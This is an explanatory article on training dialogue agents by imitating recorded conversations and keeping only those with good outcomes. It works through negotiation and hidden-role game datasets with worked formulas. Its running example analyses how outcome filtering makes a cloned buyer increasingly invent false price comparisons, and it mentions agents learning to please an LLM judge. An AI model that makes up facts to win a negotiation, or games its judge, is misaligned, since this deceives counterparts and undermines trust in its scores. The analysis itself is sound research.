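# What a dialogue agent inherits when it is trained to imitate conversations labelled by outcome

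## Learning to converse from recorded conversations

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation to get something done, such as agreeing on a price or talking a friend into a trip. Recent ones mostly run on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by picking among them. To prepare a language model for this work, developers commonly collect recordings of people or other programs holding similar conversations, and train the model to produce what they said at each point. They often discard the conversations that ended badly and train on the rest. Research groups still use this simple method in 2026, mostly as the first of two training stages. But a recording of a buyer getting a good deal includes anything the buyer got wrong or made up, as well as the buyer's sound arguments.

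### A buyer and the basic terms

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation over an item listed at $275. The buyer has a target of $209, which the seller cannot see. Suppose a researcher has several thousand recordings of buyers in this position and wants an agent that buys well. Suppose also that some of these buyers told the seller that similar items sell for $180 nearby. The scenario contains no prices of comparable items, so the buyers made the $180 up.

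A **transcript** is the full record of one such conversation, including each party's messages and actions. It is made up of **turns**, each a single message or action by one party. "Would you take $150?" is a turn, and so is the click that submits a formal offer. The **counterpart** is the other party in the conversation, which for this buyer is the seller.

A **policy** is the rule by which an agent chooses its next message or action, given what it has seen so far. A buyer's policy could be as simple as opening at $150, adding $15 after each refusal, and walking away above $209. A language model's policy consists of the probabilities it gives to each possible reply, rather than a list of written rules. After a refusal at $150, the model might offer $165 most of the time and occasionally jump to $209.

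The **demonstrator** is the person or model whose recorded turns an agent is trained to imitate, and the **clone** is the trained agent. If paid volunteers played the buyers, the volunteers are the demonstrators and the buying agent trained on their turns is their clone. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a model as the demonstrator because good human conversations are hard to collect in bulk. It had GPT-4, a large model from OpenAI, play both parties in invented social situations, then trained a much smaller model on the results.

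An **outcome label** is a mark or score for how a whole conversation ended, such as "won", "deal reached" or "goal rated 8 out of 10". If the buyer closes at $190, the conversation gets a good label, which applies to every turn, including the invented $180. Outcome filtering means training only on transcripts whose labels are good enough.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is further training of a language model to raise the probability it gives to chosen example texts. The researcher feeds in a conversation up to the seller's "I can't go below $250" and adjusts the model to make the buyer's recorded answer more probable. **Behavioural cloning** is supervised training of a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded choices, here the buyer's offers and arguments. With language models, the two are usually but not always the same. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned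 a model to play the party game Werewolf on 331 games annotated by 17 experienced players, and also on strategy guides and explanations of players' slang. They call all of this behaviour cloning, but strictly speaking only the game records contain choices to reproduce.

### From steering a van to dividing hats

The first version of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with a calculated steering direction. When Pomerleau described this version in *ALVINN*, he still only hoped to train the network on a human's driving. Wang and colleagues, like many others, trace behavioural cloning to ALVINN, which is slightly too early if they mean this first version.

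A few years later, Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that he had done this. A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to reproduce the person's steering direction from each camera image. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

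Pomerleau also ran into two difficulties that matter for conversation. First, the driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, and these errors became training examples. Pomerleau replaced some old examples at random so that the bad ones would not pile up. Second, a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back to it. He created the missing examples in software by shifting each image sideways to 14 new positions and correcting the steering to match. Transcripts can't be extended this way, because no simple calculation gives the right thing to say after a mistake that none of the recorded buyers made.

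Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit the computer scientist Donald Michie with proposing behavioural cloning and naming it. Michie also worked on an early example in aviation, *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), which turned flight-simulator logs into a decision tree that acted as the autopilot. The method was attractive because skilled people often cannot put their skill into rules. The University of New South Wales page *Behavioural Cloning* calls such abilities "subcognitive skills". A log stores each action with the situation that gave rise to it, and a learning program finds rules that reproduce the behaviour. Haggling is plausibly a subcognitive skill too.

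In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to negotiation in free language. They collected 5,808 conversations between pairs of paid online workers and trained a neural network to predict each word of the dialogue from the speaker's private goals and the preceding words. Each conversation gave two training examples, one from each side, so every worker was the demonstrator in one and the counterpart in the other. They then added a second stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a score for the result and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher.

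### Why imitation still comes first

Lewis and colleagues trained their agents first by imitation and then by reinforcement, which is still the usual order for social agents in 2026. They kept some imitation in the second stage because agents that practise only against each other can drift away from language a person would write. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one update on the human conversations.

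Newer work gives more practical reasons. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, first fine-tuned their models on the turns of winning players, mainly to teach them the format that the game software requires for messages and actions. The turns came from 292 games won by three stronger language models. Ye and colleagues wanted their model to quickly learn the stock strategies and terminology of Werewolf, such as "Goldwater", which means a player whose innocence a special role has confirmed. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, criticise behavioural cloning as static and have a single model learn by playing every part in a conversation, but even they begin their role-play experiments with supervised fine-tuning.

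Hua and colleagues offer the best evidence on when imitation must come before reinforcement learning, because they trained the same small model on six tasks. Reinforcement learning alone was enough for four of them. The other two, both price bargaining, needed imitation first, because the untrained buyer hardly ever opened below its own target and reinforcement learning can only reward moves that the agent sometimes makes. Imitation therefore seems unnecessary when the model already makes the useful moves sometimes. Otherwise, the model learns them from the demonstrators, and reinforcement learning starts from the demonstrators' habits.

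### Bargaining

Three collections of human negotiations recur throughout this research. In Deal or No Deal, two people divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person sees only their own values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. They chat until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters what they think the split was. If the entries conflict, both get zero. The outcome label is the number of points scored under these rules.

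*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 1,030 dialogues, keeps this structure but gives the goods a meaning. Two participants play campsite neighbours who divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each has a private order of priority, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its place in that order, so the maximum score is 36. Before the talks, participants also prepared reasons for their priorities, such as a planned hike that calls for more water. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction with the result and how much they liked their opponent. Some were content with a poor score because they found the other side's reasons convincing. Filtering such transcripts by points alone discards those conversations, although Chawla and colleagues argue that they might still be called successful.

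Points from different rounds are also hard to compare. Six points out of ten is a strong result when both parties want the same items but a weak one when they want different items. Hua and colleagues therefore rescale the scores in both games relative to the best result a player could get from an efficient split in which neither side would prefer the other's share.

The third collection, from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), contains 6,682 dialogues in which paid workers bargained as buyer and seller over the prices of items from 1,402 real Craigslist advertisements. Both saw the listing price, but only the buyer saw a target, set at 50, 70 or 90% of that price. In one dialogue, the item is a ten-year-old television, also listed at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer complains about its age and offers $150, the seller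 counters with $245 and free delivery, and they settle on $225 with delivery included.

A formula turns the final price into a label. In the version that Hua and colleagues use, the buyer's score is

> (listing price − agreed price) ÷ (listing price − target price),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. For the buyer with the $209 target, a deal at $225 gives 50 ÷ 66, or about 0.76, and the seller gets the remaining 0.24. A deal at $190 scores 1, the same as a deal at exactly $209. Paying the full $275 scores 0, which is also the score when time runs out. He and colleagues at Stanford had used a different scale, with zero at the midpoint between target and listing price ($242 here) and −1 for no agreement. On that scale the $225 deal is worth about 0.52. Both formulas take in the price and nothing about how the buyer got it.

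Instructions and incentives also shaped how people negotiated in these collections. Chawla and colleagues showed participants a video that advised them to start with high offers and argue from personal needs, and paid them a bonus for each point. The Stanford group encouraged its workers to embellish the item and negotiate side offers. A model trained to imitate these negotiators is therefore partly imitating people who were following such instructions.

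### Role-play with private goals

Many conversations don't end with a price or points. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) introduced an environment of the same name for testing social skill in these conversations as well as in bargaining. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a personality, an occupation and a secret. Two agents, each a model or a person, play the characters. Each agent sees the scenario, its own profile and its own goal, but not the other's goal. Strangers see none of each other's profiles, while friends, relatives and partners see everything except the secret. On its turn, an agent can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns.

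A judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it gained new and important information |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept hidden what it wanted to hide |
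| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship and its standing improved or suffered |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term gains |

The judge can be a person, but in training it is normally a language model, called an LLM judge. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters and considered it a usable substitute, especially for scoring goal completion, finances and relationships. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another. Wang and colleagues filtered training transcripts by the goal score alone, because GPT-4 matched people best on that score. Jiang and colleagues combine the scores on all seven dimensions into a single reward. None of the seven measures truthfulness directly, though a judge may count a lie as a breach of social rules.

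### Hidden-role games

The remaining evidence comes from party games in which some players conceal who they are. In the six-player Werewolf that He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon use, two werewolves know each other and play against four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. One villager, the Seer, learns whether a chosen player is a werewolf, and another, the Witch, has one potion that saves and one that kills. Each day the survivors speak in turn and vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. In Undercover, a related game, four players share a secret word, two others have a similar one, and all must describe their word without saying it.

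In hidden-role games, the rules determine the label, a win or a loss, so no judge is needed. He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon train on social games for this reason, since LLM judges are costly and inconsistent, and an agent in training can learn to please the judge without getting better at the task. They picked hidden-role games from a larger set because these best separate strong models from weak ones and test the ability to deduce and persuade. But a team's result is weak evidence of how well each member played. A villager who accuses the wrong player on the first day still has a winning transcript if the others recover. Ye and colleagues make the same objection about human experts, whose games contain good and poor decisions on both the winning and losing sides. Hidden-role games also require deception, since a werewolf has to mislead the village, whereas a buyer in a sale can get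 a good price without making anything up.

### The question of inheritance

The researcher with the $275 listing can now train an agent by sorting the transcripts with the price formula, keeping the buyers who paid least and fine-tuning a model on their turns. Those buyers may have opened low and waited patiently. Some of them also cited the $180 they had made up, and others probably won only because the seller was in a hurry. The label doesn't distinguish between honest tactics, lies and luck. Which parts of the buyers' behavior does the model learn, and how does selection by outcome change what it learns?

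## How a transcript becomes a policy

To train on a transcript, the researcher first converts it into training examples. Each example pairs everything a speaker could see just before a turn with the turn the speaker then took. Training adjusts the model until it gives those recorded turns a high probability. Most of what the model inherits from the speakers it imitates follows from this aim.

### From transcript to exercises

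In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) prepared bargaining conversations, typically five to ten turns long, in this way. When the target is turn 4, the input contains the instructions, the item description and turns 1 to 3. When the target is turn 5, the input also includes turn 4.

The input should contain what the speaker knows and nothing else. In one exercise from Wang and colleagues, a character called Samuel tries to talk a friend, Mia, into a weekend trip. The input contains the scenario, Samuel's own goal and secret, what he can see of Mia's profile and the two messages so far. Mia's goal and secret are listed as "Unknown". For the buyer with the $275 listing, the input would contain the advertisement, the $209 target and the messages, but not the lowest price the seller would take. A model trained with that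 price in its input would learn to rely on it, but no real seller would reveal it.

Sometimes the researcher also has to remove parts of the transcript. Bergemann and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as their demonstrator, which writes out its reasoning before each message. They deleted this reasoning from the earlier turns in the input because the clone would not have it in a live negotiation.

Next, the researcher decides whose turns the model learns to imitate. To train on only the buyer's turns, the researcher masks the seller's messages, which means they stay in the input but the training program ignores how well the model predicts them. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, do the same with agents that repair software, masking the computer's responses and training on all of the agent's turns at once. The choice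 can differ between conversations. Wang and colleagues select by participant, so a conversation may supply Samuel's turns but not Mia's.

The last step in preparing the transcripts is to write every action as text. Wang and colleagues record each action in two fields, its type and its content. Bergemann and colleagues use separate commands for sending a message, making an offer and responding to one, so that a price mentioned in passing never counts as binding. The model learns this format by imitation, just as it learns to bargain.

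### The loss on one turn

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For imitation it is

> L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, everything in the input before turn t, and aₜ is the recorded turn. π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gives that turn, and θ is the set of the model's adjustable numbers. The sum runs over every turn that counts in every transcript.

After the seller refused $150, the recorded buyer answered "Would you take $165?" A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose for simplicity that this turn has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Its probability is then 0.10, and its loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts θ slightly to raise this probability. If it reaches 0.25, the loss on this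 turn falls to about 1.39.

Another recorded buyer answered the same refusal with "Similar ones go for $180 nearby," and the calculation is the same. The formula has no term for the final price, for whether the statement was true, or for whether this turn helped or hurt. An outcome label can affect the result only by determining which transcripts are included in the sum.

### What the loss converges to

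Suppose the collection contains 1,000 conversations with this same history, and that in 200 of them the buyer next cites a lower price elsewhere. Let q be the probability that the model gives to citing one. The average loss on this choice is

> −0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q)

A model that cites a price with probability q = 0.05 has an average loss of 0.64, and one that does so half the time has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest at q = 0.2, where it is 0.50 and its derivative, −0.2/q + 0.8/(1 − q), is zero. At q = 0 the loss would be infinite, because the model would assign zero probability to citing a price, which some buyers in the recordings did.

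The same holds for any number of options. With ample data and a flexible enough model, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrators' conditional distribution of turns, meaning how often they took each possible turn after each history. So if the demonstrators used a tactic in 20% of matching situations, the clone uses it in about 20% of them too, whether or not the researcher wanted it to. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives an upper limit on the gap between the distribution of whole transcripts the clone would produce and the demonstrator's. The limit, stated in squared Hellinger distance (which is zero when two distributions are identical), halves each time the number of transcripts doubles. This result holds for demonstrators who act partly at random, provided that some setting of the model reproduces their policy.

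The 20% rate applies to matching situations, so a strategy's overall share can still change. If buyers cite a price only after a refusal, and do so 20% of the time, the tactic appears in 10% of conversations when half of the recorded sellers refused. If the same clone faces sellers who refuse 90% of the time, the tactic appears in 18% of conversations, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Long histories almost never repeat word for word, so the model has to treat similar ones as matching. If it memorises instead, it gives the one recorded reply to each history a probability near 1, and the argument about proportions no longer applies. Wang and colleagues went through their data 20 times, so some memorisation is plausible. Bergemann and colleagues found evidence of generalisation. Before fine-tuning, their buyers' share of the available gains varied by 15 to 25 percentage points between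 cheap and expensive items. Afterwards it varied by 7 to 9 points, even against an opponent that played no part in training. They conclude that the clone had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value rather than simply memorising prices.

### A blend of demonstrators

The recordings come from many buyers, so the 20% could come from every buyer citing an invented price now and then, or from a few doing it constantly. Minimizing the loss produces a different clone in each case.

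Let demonstrator i supply a share wᵢ of the transcripts and have the policy πᵢ. The chance that the next recorded turn after history h is a then equals

> P(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) × πᵢ(a | h)

which is a weighted blend of the demonstrators' policies. The weight P(i | h) is the probability that demonstrator i is the one speaking, given the conversation so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to

> wᵢ × πᵢ(a₁ | h₁) × πᵢ(a₂ | h₂) × …

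with one factor for each turn the speaker has already taken. The seller's replies drop out, as long as sellers were paired with buyers at random and respond only to what they can read.

Suppose a fifth of the buyers are inventors, who answer a refusal with a made-up price 90% of the time, while the rest do so 2.5% of the time. A clone trained on all of them would make up a price after a first refusal 20% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025). If it does and the seller refuses again, the chance of another made-up price rises to about 81%, because nine in ten of the recorded buyers with that history were inventors. If it had answered the first refusal honestly, the chance would be about 5%. The clone can learn this pattern without labels for the inventors or a list of demonstrators, because it is trained to predict what a speaker says next, and a speaker's earlier turns are good evidence about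 the later ones. Such a clone would be honest in most conversations and make things up repeatedly in a minority of them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler blend in which every demonstrator has the same weight whatever the input. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights depend on the input. This difference affects whether a clone can do better than the people it copies.

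### How a clone can outdo its demonstrators

With equal weights, the clone's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, so it cannot exceed the best demonstrator's score. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a model that samples each action with exactly the probability it predicts for that action.

The limit no longer applies when the weights follow skill. Suppose a mechanic scores 0.8 when bargaining over cars and 0.4 over phones, while a phone dealer does the reverse. Each averages 0.6 over an equal mix of the two goods. If the mechanic took part in 90% of the recorded car sales and the dealer in 90% of the phone sales, the clone bargains mostly like the mechanic over cars and like the dealer over phones. It averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.76. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They prove that, with two demonstrators, it requires that the better one in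 a given situation, on the whole, appear in it more often than the other.

A clone can also gain from the temperature developers set when it generates text. At temperature 1, the model samples from its predicted probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the common choices. Lowering the temperature would affect the buyer's options after a refusal as follows.

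| Next move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $165 | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| Point to the item's age | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| Cite a lower price elsewhere | 20% | 11% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the clone does whatever most demonstrators would have done, so if each of them makes different mistakes, it avoids those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three chess models on human games from the website Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player in their training data. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position, and most of that gain came from a few positions in which a typical weak player might blunder.

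The model trained on games up to 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players choose more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to remove, and they measured less variety in that set of games. Abreu and colleagues show the same mechanism in a more controlled experiment. They generated texts by 100 simulated experts, who each got 20% of a set of invented facts right and made their errors independently. A model trained on these texts gave the correct answer more than 80% of the time when it always chose its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

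Negotiators' faults are less independent than that. If most buyers open too high, a low temperature makes the clone do so almost every time. A low temperature also makes the clone less likely to invent a price at the first refusal, but once it has cited one invented price, citing another is the majority choice, and a low temperature makes that more likely still. Temperature also acts on tokens, so a popular tactic that people phrase in many ways can be chosen less often than a less popular one with a stock opening.

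Abreu and colleagues describe another route, skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts from different demonstrators, none of whom knew them all. A clone might similarly combine one buyer's patient opening with another's knowledge of televisions, though the experiments involved chains of facts, not conversations.

### Statements that lose their basis

So far the false claim has come from a buyer who made it up, but a clone can also learn to make false claims from honest buyers. Suppose a fifth of the buyers had checked local advertisements before the talks, found a similar item at $180, and said so. The log contains their messages but not the advertisements. A clone trained on it will cite $180 about as often as they did, without having checked any advertisements.

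Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this problem with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box, which is each box half the time. The clone doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. Its model then gives a prize a probability of 1, because every opened box in the recordings held one, although the correct probability is one half.

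The mistake lies in treating the clone's own action as evidence. A demonstrator's choice of box 1 reveals where the prize is, whereas the clone's choice reveals nothing. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. After watching a demonstrator, the right update is

> P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

When the clone itself took the action, the middle factor P(a | θ) must be dropped. Ordinary imitation keeps it because the model treats its own earlier turns exactly like recorded ones.

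A longer example in the same work shows how the ordinary update can mislead the clone. The clone learns from a demonstrator who knows which of five slot machines is best and plays it 60% of the time. It then chooses among the machines for 20 rounds. In three sample runs with the ordinary update, the clone mostly repeated its early choices and settled on a wrong machine in two of them. With the corrected update, it tried more machines at first and ended on the best one in all three runs.

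In the bargaining case, once the clone has written that similar items sell for $180, the blend shifts towards buyers who had seen such an advertisement. Those buyers could hold firm because they could buy elsewhere, and the clone holds firm too. If the seller asks where the cheaper item is, the clone will most likely give a location, as the recorded buyers did. This differs from the earlier shift towards the inventors, which only reproduced the recorded mix of buyers. Here the hidden fact is about the market, and the clone can't make a cheaper item available by writing that one exists.

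Ortega and colleagues point out that this bias remains however large the data and however flexible the model. Their remedy is to let the clone act and have a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact show what they would have done at each point. They considered correcting the bias from fixed recordings alone an open problem. The bias shrinks when the visible conversation reveals the hidden fact, so the researcher could also reduce it by recording what the buyers had looked up and including that in the input.

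### Misleading cues

A clone can also fail because it is given too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, since a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. When driving, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian instead.

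They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted held-out recordings better but played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment with a simulated car. A network that saw the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that did not, but drove little more than half as far between failures. A low loss on recordings is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

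In a dialogue, the speaker's own past turns make up much of the model's input. Suppose a buyer who has just raised an offer usually raises it again, because a stubborn seller causes both raises. The model might learn to predict the second raise from the first instead of from the seller's behavior. It would then keep raising its offer even after the seller had begun to lower the price.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis and attributes the brake-light failure to a shortage of data. With enough recordings in which the light or the hazard appears without the other, the network could learn which one matters. But the paper agrees that a cause the learner never observes does harm even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both problems as effects of hidden factors within one framework.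 The difference still matters in practice for the researcher with the $275 listing, because more varied transcripts may teach the clone to respond to the seller but will not supply the advertisement that a buyer saw and the log left out.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar conversations

Even a clone with the right information and cues makes some mistakes, and each mistake becomes part of the conversation history for the next turn. If the model is playing a buyer and accidentally offers $300 for a $275 item, it is now in a conversation that no recorded buyer had, so it has little relevant training data to guide its next message.

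Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the clone's probability of a wrong choice on a history from the recordings, T the number of turns it takes, and let each turn cost between 0 and 1. Then

> clone's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

The chance that the clone leaves familiar situations is at most ε at each turn, so it is at most Tε over a conversation of T turns. Once it has left them, it may do badly on up to T remaining turns. With an error rate of 1% and ten turns, the extra loss could reach 1, against 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences for later turns. Doubling the number of turns quadruples the bound. Some tasks do reach this growth, but the bound describes the worst case. For example, a seller who laughs off a typing error would bring the buyer back to a familiar situation.

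*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard repair, DAgger. The clone acts, the demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and the researcher adds these answers to the data and retrains the clone. If a demonstrator can recover from any single mistake with little loss, the clone's extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². Pomerleau's shifted road images served the same purpose without a demonstrator. To use DAgger for dialogue, someone has to read the clone's conversations and supply better replies.

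For years, many researchers took the T² bound to mean that plain imitation is badly suited to long tasks. Foster and colleagues changed that conclusion without contradicting the bound. The older analysis starts from a given error rate per turn. They asked how many transcripts the learner needs, and they analysed the logarithmic loss that language models already use, which fits the distribution of whole transcripts. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

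> demonstrator's expected score − clone's expected score ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest possible total score, |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n the number of transcripts. The number of turns does not appear. A bargain scored once, from 0 to 1 by its final price, has R = 1, so a longer conversation needs no more transcripts as long as the model uses the same parameters at every turn, as language models do. If every turn earns its own score, R grows with length and so does the gap, but only in proportion.

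Real buyers vary in what they do, and the guarantee is weaker when demonstrators act partly at random. Halving the gap between the agent's performance and the demonstrators' can then take four times as many transcripts instead of twice as many. When every turn earns a score, the number of transcripts needed can again grow with the square of the conversation's length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case, even one that consults the demonstrator during training. When there is only a single score at the end, the number needed still doesn't depend on length.

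All of these results assume that the learner sees what the demonstrator acted on and that some setting of the model reproduces the demonstrator's policy. The first assumption fails for the buyer with the unlogged advertisement, and the second may well fail when a small model copies a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when the second fails, errors can then build up again under the usual training. Better methods exist in principle, but there is a limit to how much any computationally efficient method can improve on it.

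Lauffer and colleagues found that when language-model agents were trained to imitate software repair, which can take 80 turns, their histories moved further from the demonstrators' as the work went on. To supply the missing situations, they let the clone begin a task and handed over to a stronger model at a random point within the first 30 turns. They then trained only on the stronger model's part of the successful attempts. In one case, the stronger model found and fixed a bug after the clone had searched for it without success for 29 turns. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way solved 14% more problems than one trained by ordinary imitation, and a model with 32 billion solved 13% more. The gain is consistent with the theory if the clones were too small to reproduce their demonstrators fully, though the study did not test that explanation. In a bargaining version, a skilled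 buyer would take over after the clone had offered too much or cited a price it could not support, and the model would be trained on how the buyer recovers from the mistake.

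## What keeping only successful conversations does

A clone reproduces the mix of turns in its training data. Outcome filtering changes that mix by removing transcripts, so its effect on the clone is easy to calculate.

### The effect on one turn

Take all the transcripts that reach the same history h, and let π(a | h) be the fraction in which the demonstrator's next turn was a. The researcher now deletes the transcripts that ended badly. By Bayes' rule, turn a follows h in this fraction of the remaining ones:

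> π′(a | h) = π(a | h) × P(success | h, a) ÷ P(success | h)

P(success | h, a) is the chance that a conversation ended well after turn a was taken at point h. P(success | h) is the average of that chance over the turns the demonstrators took at h. A clone that fits the remaining transcripts exactly has the policy π′.

Suppose 44% of buyers whose first offer was refused got a good price, but 60% of those who responded with a made-up comparison did. Keeping only the successful conversations makes that response 0.60 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.36, times as common.

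Filtering can't add a turn that no demonstrator took, because the formula multiplies each turn's original probability, and zero stays zero. The multiplier is also at most 1 divided by the average chance of success, so a turn can become at most about 2.3 times as common if 44% of conversations succeed, and at most 20 times as common if 5% do.

P(success | h, a) reflects everything that happened after the turn, including the demonstrator's later moves and the seller's replies. If the buyers who open low also tend to be patient, the probability for a low opening is higher partly because of their patience.

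### The effect on tactics

To compare two tactics, divide one formula by the other. The average cancels, leaving

> new odds of A against B = old odds × (success rate of A ÷ success rate of B)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 recorded buyers invent price comparisons and 60% of them succeed, while 40% of the other 800 succeed. Keeping only the successful conversations leaves 120 with an invented comparison and 320 without, so the share with one rises from 20% to 27.3% (120 ÷ 440). The odds of an invented comparison, initially 1 to 4, increase by a factor of 1.5 because buyers who invent comparisons succeed 1.5 times as often as those who don't.

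The researcher can then let the clone bargain, filter its conversations the same way, and train it again. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

| Rounds of filtering | Share of conversations with an invention | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 58.7% |

After three rounds, the success rate has risen by only 5 percentage points, but invention has more than doubled. A researcher who tracked only the success rate would see slow, steady progress and miss the increase in invention.

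These figures assume that the clone fits the kept data exactly and that the success rates stay at 60% and 40%. The rates would change if sellers learned to ask where the cheaper item was, or if the clone used the tactic less skilfully than the people it copied.

A tactic that makes no difference to success keeps the same share of the conversations. If the inventors also succeeded 40% of the time, the researcher would keep 80 of their conversations and 320 of the others, so invention's share would still be 20%. If invention succeeded only 30% of the time, its share would fall to 15.8% after one round and 9.5% after three.

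With more than two tactics, a tactic gains share only while its success rate is above the current average, which rises from round to round. Suppose 60% of buyers simply haggle and succeed 40% of the time, 30% point out a real defect and succeed 50% of the time, and 10% invent a price and succeed 60% of the time. The share of buyers who point out a defect climbs to 40% by the fifth round and then declines, and the share who invent a price overtakes it in the seventh. An honest tactic can therefore spread for several rounds and still lose out to a lie that works slightly better.

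### Filtering as a form of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the average score of the conversations that the agent itself has. Filtering seems to do something else, since the model only imitates other people's conversations. But the two are closely related, and researchers have known this for a long time. In **reward-weighted regression**, a method from robotics, the learner imitates every recorded attempt but gives each a weight that depends on its score:

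> maximise Σ R(τ) log π(τ)

Here τ is a transcript, R(τ) is its outcome label, and π(τ) is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's turns in it. If the label is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures drop out of the sum, which makes this outcome filtering. With graded labels, a conversation rated 8 counts more than one rated 4.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, spell out the link for language models. Let p be the probability of a transcript under the clone and p₀ its probability under the demonstrators. The clone's average score equals the average of R × p/p₀ over the demonstrators' transcripts, provided the clone does nothing that the demonstrators never did. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Therefore

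> clone's average score ≥ average of R × (1 + log p − log p₀)

Only log p depends on the model, so raising the right-hand side is reward-weighted imitation. Filtered fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the score that reinforcement learning tries to raise directly. The bound is exact when the clone behaves like the demonstrators and loosens as its behaviour moves away from theirs. The buyers' example shows how fast the bound loosens.

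| Share of invention in the clone | Clone's actual success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 27.3% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 58.0% | −4.5% |

The bound peaks at 27.3%, so training stops there, although the success rate would keep rising to 60% if the clone always invented a price. The loose bound helps here because it limits how much the clone adopts the lie in one round, but it limits the spread of good tactics just as much.

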